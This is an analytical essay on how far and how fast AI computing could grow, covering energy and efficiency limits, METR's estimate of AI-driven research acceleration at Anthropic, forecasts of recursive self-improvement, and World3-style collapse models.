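Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on energy. It estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these factors give a 300,000-fold increase. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

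The world uses about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels would have to cover most of the planet to capture that much.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) accounts for such side effects. It is an economic model in which investment pays for chips and research, the resulting AI automates work, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Its constraints include the cost of expanding factories quickly, the energy supply and the heat that computers release into the environment.

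The energy available and the energy each operation uses limit how much computing Earth can support. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If computers used 1% of that and ran at the CMOS limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, they could perform about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year.

One per cent is about 60 times as much energy as the world now uses. If it came from nuclear power instead of sunlight, the waste heat would average about 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the present warming effect of human emissions.

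By Forethought's figures for electricity use and efficiency, AI chips in 2025 could perform roughly 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year. The cap is about a hundred million times higher, or 27 doublings away. At the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years, reaching it would take a little over fifty years. Software could still make each operation more useful after the hardware reached the cap.

How fast factories and power stations could multiply is a separate question from how far. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it finds that almost nobody has estimated how long it would then take to build particular physical technologies, such as swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. The one example it cites is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy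 with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double within weeks. At four weeks per doubling, a 300,000-fold expansion would take less than a year and a half. But a chip factory is much harder to copy than a solar panel, so chip production would probably take longer to double.

### How little is known about the limit for software

Forethought estimates that, on Earth, software has the most room to improve, but this estimate has the weakest basis because it starts from one example of an efficient learner, the human brain. The limits on chips, by comparison, follow from thermodynamics.

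Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. It expected training GPT-6 to take about 10²⁹, assuming the step up from GPT-4 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times more computation to learn than a person does, so matching the brain would improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten for improving on the brain, because people spend only a small part of their time on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the figure of 12 is the midpoint.

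The range covers a factor of a million, and the starting point is uncertain too. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rate nobody knows well. If the brain's rate were a hundred times higher, the gap between the model and the brain would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three.

A newborn brain also starts with structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out that evolution. An AI model has to get the equivalent structure from its designers or its training data. If getting any of it takes a lot of compute, a human lifetime is an unfair comparison and the headroom is smaller.

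The limit could also be higher than Forethought thinks. Computer scientists have very few proofs of how much computing a practical task needs, and in October 2026 AI models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit that many in the field had believed in. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says that 12 orders of magnitude could be too low.

A 10¹²-fold gain in efficiency would increase AI's capability by a much smaller factor. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The length of task a model could do, called its time horizon, rose roughly as the 0.45th power of its training compute. If better software has the same effect as more training compute, a 10¹²-fold gain would lengthen the time horizon about 280,000 times. A model that could initially do tasks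 as long as a 40-hour work week could then do tasks that would take one person about 5,600 years. The relationship is known over only about four orders of magnitude and flattened slightly at the top, so the true gain could be much smaller.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, using up 12 orders of magnitude of headroom would take about 22 years. It would run out much sooner only if the research itself sped up.

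### METR's study of Anthropic

The best current evidence of such a speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks, from August to October, on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

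METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

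Part of the increase appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae reports that an earlier estimate, published with the company's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer internal models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

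METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once without any feedback loop.

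Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers little weight. By Greenblatt's formula, even a true twelvefold gain in labour would make software progress only 3.9 times as fast with the same chips.

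People still directed the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Anthropic was therefore still some way from the fully automated loop the formula describes.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes how much of it comes from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments. METR had ruled out the computing used to train the final models as the cause, but research computing is separate. If labour and research computing both double, progress becomes twice as fast, whereas doubling labour alone would make it only 46% faster. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. On that view, limits on research computing would slow the loop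 considerably.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because METR had to let Anthropic remove any non-public information from METR's report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

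METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would stop progress within the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Even a reliable doubling in the speed of progress would not show that r is above 1. Suppose r is only 0.5 and total research effort has been growing by 50% a year, which raises efficiency by 22% a year. If help from AI makes total effort grow by 125% in the next year, efficiency rises by 50%. Progress would then be more than twice as fast, even though the loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration. A better test would be whether progress keeps speeding up while the number of chips stays the same, but companies are buying chips too quickly for anyone to run that test.

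### Forecasts of further acceleration

Many forecasters took the study as a sign that full automation of AI research was close. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put it less than a year away. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by year's end.

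Some informed people had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

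These forecasts extrapolate from a change in speed that is uncertain by more than a factor of two. They also assume that AI assistance will become full automation without a long delay. That step could be slow, because people would still have to do whatever AI does worst, which would limit the pace of everything else. However, METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

### The case for slower growth

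Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes the opposite, that computing power limits research and extra labour adds nothing. Better algorithms then come only from more experiments. If computing for experiments and computing for training both grow at a rate g, the efficiency of algorithms eventually grows at r × g, and effective compute at (1 + r) × g. The time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the horizon.

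They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. When they added human researchers to the model, halving computing growth still cut growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45%.

The model rules out a software explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be evidence against one. It also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months, but they have since doubled about every 3.6 months. The model can explain this only if computing for research and training grew almost twice as fast as before. METR ruled that out for training at Anthropic, though only for the period since October 2025, and Tadepalli's argument suggests that computing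 for experiments may have grown much faster.

The predicted slowdown can't be tested yet because it depends on spending after 2028. Companies can't keep multiplying their budgets every year, and Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself implies that AI could not make up the difference. If the prediction and the estimate are both right, progress will slow when spending on new chips slows, while most of the physical headroom is still unused.

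## Overshoot and collapse, from the World3 model to data-centre power

Progress reaches a plateau when it slows because spending slows. A collapse happens only if growth also responds late to its limit and overuse lowers that limit. Deer without predators meet both conditions when they overgraze their range, because the herd keeps growing for a time after the plants have begun to die.

### How a shrinking ceiling turns growth into collapse

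The delayed ceiling that Yukalov and colleagues added to the logistic equation shows how a collapse unfolds:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K), with K(t) = A + B × N(t − τ)

Suppose the natural ceiling A is 100, B is −2, N starts at 1 and the delay τ is three doubling times. Each unit of N then destroys two units of the ceiling after that delay. Solving the equation numerically gives roughly the following.

| Time (in early doubling times) | N | Ceiling K |
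|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 92 |
| 6 | 38 | 85 |
| 7 | 51 | 72 |
| 8 | 56 | 52 |
| 9 | 44 | 24 |
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 |

Just before time 7, N passes A/2, the level that will bring the ceiling to zero. At that moment the ceiling is still above 70 and N is still growing. The rise takes almost eight doubling times and the fall takes about two.

The damage has to be strong as well as late. In their 2009 paper, Yukalov and colleagues showed that if B is between −1 and 0, N settles at a steady level however long the delay. For stronger damage, that level is stable only if the delay is shorter than

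arccos(1/B) / (a√(B² − 1))

This is about 8.5 doubling times when B is −1.1, three when B is −1.5 and half a doubling time when B is −5. N can survive a longer delay. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2012), in *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity*, found a second threshold. N oscillates for ever when the delay is between the two thresholds, and falls to zero only when the delay exceeds the second.

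### World3's stocks and feedbacks

The best-known application of this idea to the whole world is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club, an international group of businessmen, politicians and scientists, commissioned it from a team at MIT, which built a computer model called World3. The model simulates five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

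Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more goods, including new factories. Other loops slow growth down. Food per person falls as population rises, which raises the death rate. Mines become harder to work as the best ores run out, so a growing share of capital goes into extracting resources, leaving less for everything else. The model also contains long delays. Families take a generation or two to adjust their size to higher incomes, and pollution does harm long after factories release it.

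In the standard run, which assumes no major change in policy or values, industry grows until it has used up much of the resources it needs. Extracting the rest then takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out machines. Industry shrinks, and the farms and hospitals that depend on its products fail too. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls.

The standard run assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by a fraction r each year, a supply that would last S years at the present rate lasts only

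ln(1 + rS) / r

years. With growth of 4% a year, 250 years shrink to 60, and doubling the supply adds just 16 more. The team tried this and several other changes, adding each to the ones before.

| Change to the standard run | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| None | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Recycling cuts resource use per product to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution per product also falls to a quarter | Shortage of food |
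| Yields per hectare also double | Pollution again |

In the last run, industry grew fourfold, which cancelled the fourfold cut in pollution per product. The team found stable scenarios only by limiting family size and industrial output as well as improving technology. *Beyond the Limits* (Meadows, Meadows and Randers, 1992) tested such a policy with an updated model. When the policy began in 1995, the population stayed just below eight billion, but starting it twenty years later was too late to prevent collapse.

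The team insisted that these were patterns of behaviour rather than forecasts. World3 has no countries, wars or separate rich and poor populations, and it treats all non-renewable resources as one.

### World3 against fifty years of data

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data up to about 2019 for ten variables. A scenario counted as a closest fit for a variable if no other scenario matched the data better and it came within about 20% of the data in value and 50% in rate of change. Several scenarios could tie.

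| Scenario | Outcome in World3 | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse from lack of resources | 4 |
| Business as usual, twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Progress plus deliberate limits on growth | Stable | 3 |

Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but that the data did not show whether a collapse would follow. Even the first conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2020. The first three all put the 2020 population 5 or 6% below the real figure, so the population data give very little basis for choosing between them. Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part is difficult for the same reason.

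In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model itself. They varied 35 parameters one at a time and kept the changes that brought World3 closer to eight data series covering up to fifty years. This reduced the combined error by 18% compared with business as usual. The adjusted model still showed a collapse between 2024 and 2030, because resources ran out, but pollution peaked about fifty years later than before.

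Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The adjustment raised the fraction of potential workers who have or seek jobs from 0.75 to 1.02, although this fraction cannot exceed 1. It also raised the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. The error for human welfare doubled, while the fit for industrial output and pollution improved.

The fitted value of the crucial number, the original stock of resources, depended on the first guess. When the search started from twice the usual stock, it ended at 1.3 times the usual figure, and when it started from the usual stock, it ended slightly below it. The resource data were figures for fossil-fuel consumption, which measure how fast people use the fuel but give little indication of how much is left. Nebel and colleagues warn that the model's equations are valid only while the curves are rising, since a society in crisis would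 reorganise, and they advise against relying on the date of the peak. The study is therefore good evidence that World3 can reproduce past growth and still project a collapse, but weak evidence that the world will collapse by 2030.

### The missing prices

Economists objected from the start that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises. Mining companies then look for more, manufacturers switch to aluminium, and recycling becomes profitable, all before the copper runs out. Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow made this argument in the early 1970s, and William Nordhaus called the method "measurement without data".

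Defenders reply that World3 includes much of what prices are supposed to achieve. According to the 2004 edition of *Limits to Growth*, the model moves capital to wherever it is scarce almost without delay and allows for some substitution. It even treats all resources as a single stock, which assumes that any of them can replace any other at no cost. New technology needs capital and time, and Herrington points out that very optimistic assumptions about technology did not prevent declines unless society's goals changed too. Solow had expected scarcity to bring higher taxes on resources, but Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuels receive subsidies worth 6.5% of world output.

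The economists have the better case on resources. Jørgen Randers, one of the original team, has conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. World3 also treats resources as a single stock that can only run down, which leaves out the most important substitution, from fuels to sunlight and wind. But their argument from prices is weaker for pollution, because a factory that pays nothing for its emissions has no price to respond to.

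Governments can respond where markets do not. By the early 1970s, industry was making about a million tonnes a year of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The damage appeared slowly, as in the collapse model, but a 1987 international treaty restricted production. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues calibrated World3 to the years 1995 to 2012 in *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015). According to Herrington, they found that society had invested more in reducing pollution and raising food production than the scenario with doubled resources assumed. In the equation, such responses shorten τ and bring B closer to zero.

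### Cities that need innovations ever faster

Growth can also lead to a crisis without damaging its surroundings. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that larger cities produce more per person. Total wages rose as about the 1.12th power of a city's population and new patents as the 1.27th. If output is Y₀N^β, each resident costs R a year to maintain and adding a resident costs E, the city grows as

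dN/dt = (Y₀N^β − RN) / E

With β above 1, the growth rate rises with N, and a city that starts large enough would reach an infinite population at a finite date, like the world population in von Foerster's model. Since resources are finite, the city must stagnate or collapse before then, unless a major innovation changes the constants and postpones the date. For a large city, the time from that innovation to the new date is roughly proportional to N^(1−β). With β = 1.15, a city a hundred times larger has half as long before it needs the next innovation.

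The argument is weak because these exponents come from comparing cities of different sizes. New York produces more per person than a small town, but this does not prove that the town will speed up in the same way as it grows. Innovations could also change β as well as restarting the growth cycle. Chips don't fit the pattern either, since Burg and Ausubel's waves of rising density did not get shorter, and the last was the longest.

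### Heat from centuries of energy growth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), the physicist Tom Murphy calculated the consequences if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs 6,000 times that much power from sunlight. At Murphy's growth rate, human energy use would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in about 180 years and equal all of it in about 380.

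The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling that heat multiplies the temperature by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. An average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) would become about 342 kelvin, or nearly 70 °C, before counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Slower growth only postpones this. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam concluded that at about 1% annual growth, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years.

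Solar power adds little heat when it uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but the supply of sunlight is also limited. Either way, energy use on Earth cannot keep growing exponentially for many centuries. This suggests a plateau more than a collapse. Waste heat escapes to space much sooner than carbon dioxide leaves the air, so most of the direct warming would fade if people used less energy, although lasting damage such as melted ice sheets could keep the planet warmer after the heating stopped.

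### How quickly computing could use up the power supply

For computing, energy is a much nearer limit. If we express each yearly change as a multiple, then

growth in power use = growth in computing / growth in efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the efficiency of leading chips has grown 1.4-fold a year. Taking the lower figure, power use would grow about 2.9-fold a year (4/1.4). The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. At that rate, power use of one gigawatt would reach the world total in about eight years.

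| Growth in computing per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in power per year | Years from 1 GW to 3,500 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 8 |
| 4 times | 1.1 times (manufacturing gains only) | 3.6 times | 6 |
| 4 times | None (at the efficiency limit) | 4 times | 6 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 23 |
| 1.41 times (Moore's pace) | 1.4 times | About 1 | Centuries |

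Better efficiency almost offsets the growth in computing at Moore's pace, but at the pace of AI training, losing all further efficiency gains would bring the date forward by only about two years. Some of the growth in training came from longer runs, which use more energy without drawing more power. Epoch AI found that the power needed for the largest training runs was roughly doubling each year. At that rate, the eight years would become twelve.

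Money would run out before electricity. At the 2023 price of $30,000 for a 700-watt chip, a gigawatt of chips costs about $43 billion. If capacity grew 2.9 times a year from one gigawatt, buyers would have to add about 120 gigawatts in the fifth year, for over $5 trillion. In the sixth year the bill would be about $15 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world's annual output, excluding buildings and power stations. Halving the price of chips would delay this point by less than a year.

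Total demand from data centres has grown far more slowly, since most of them did not run AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put their consumption in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, an average of 47 gigawatts, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Its main projection for 2030 was about 945 terawatt-hours, just under 3% of the total, which implies growth of 15% a year. The share is much larger in some countries. Data centres used 4.4% of electricity in the United States in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected 6.7 to 12% by 2028. In Ireland they already used more than a fifth.

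By the same equation, if power grows by 15% a year and efficiency by 40%, computing grows by about 60% a year and doubles every 18 months. If efficiency reached its limit and power kept growing at the same pace, computing would still grow, but it would take about five years to double.

### Where a crash in computing could come from

The efficiency limit meets neither condition for collapse. Running chips does not use it up or lower it, so B is zero, and no chip can exceed it. A herd can outgrow what its pasture can support by eating next year's plants, but chips have no similar reserve of efficiency to draw on. Computing could crash only for other reasons, most likely finance, energy or dependence.

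Companies order chips and buildings years before they know what customers will pay, and this delay can lead investors to overshoot. If the companies borrow and then disappoint their lenders, credit shrinks, so too much investment now lowers the ceiling on investment later. Yukalov and colleagues similarly interpret the runaway solutions of their equation as booms that are fuelled by borrowing and end in crashes.

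After a financial crash, computing capacity would fall slowly at first. If capacity had been doubling every year, each chip lasted five years, and purchases suddenly stopped, only about 3% of capacity would disappear in the first year, because most chips would still be new. About 77% would remain after three years and half after four, but the rest would go in the fifth. Lenders and chip makers would therefore have several years to recover before capacity fell far. Owners could also keep old chips running for longer, though they might retire a chip sooner if its electricity cost more than it earned.

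Damage to the energy system from war, depleted fuel or a changing climate could also cause a crash, by shutting down existing data centres. A shortage of grid capacity mostly stops new ones from opening, which leads to a plateau. Damage to the energy system is closer to World3's mechanism, since burning fossil fuels uses up a stock and does harm after a long delay. But data centres use only 3% of the world's electricity, so they would contribute little to the damage and mainly be harmed by it.

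Dependence on computers would make any such loss worse. In World3's standard run, farming collapses along with industry because it has come to rely on fertiliser, pesticides and machines. Hospitals, banks and power grids rely on computers in the same way, and the grids also supply the computers' electricity. If the factories of the three companies that make the most advanced chips stopped for several years, the world would lose its newest computers about as quickly as in a financial crash. The factories would then be harder to rebuild without working computers.
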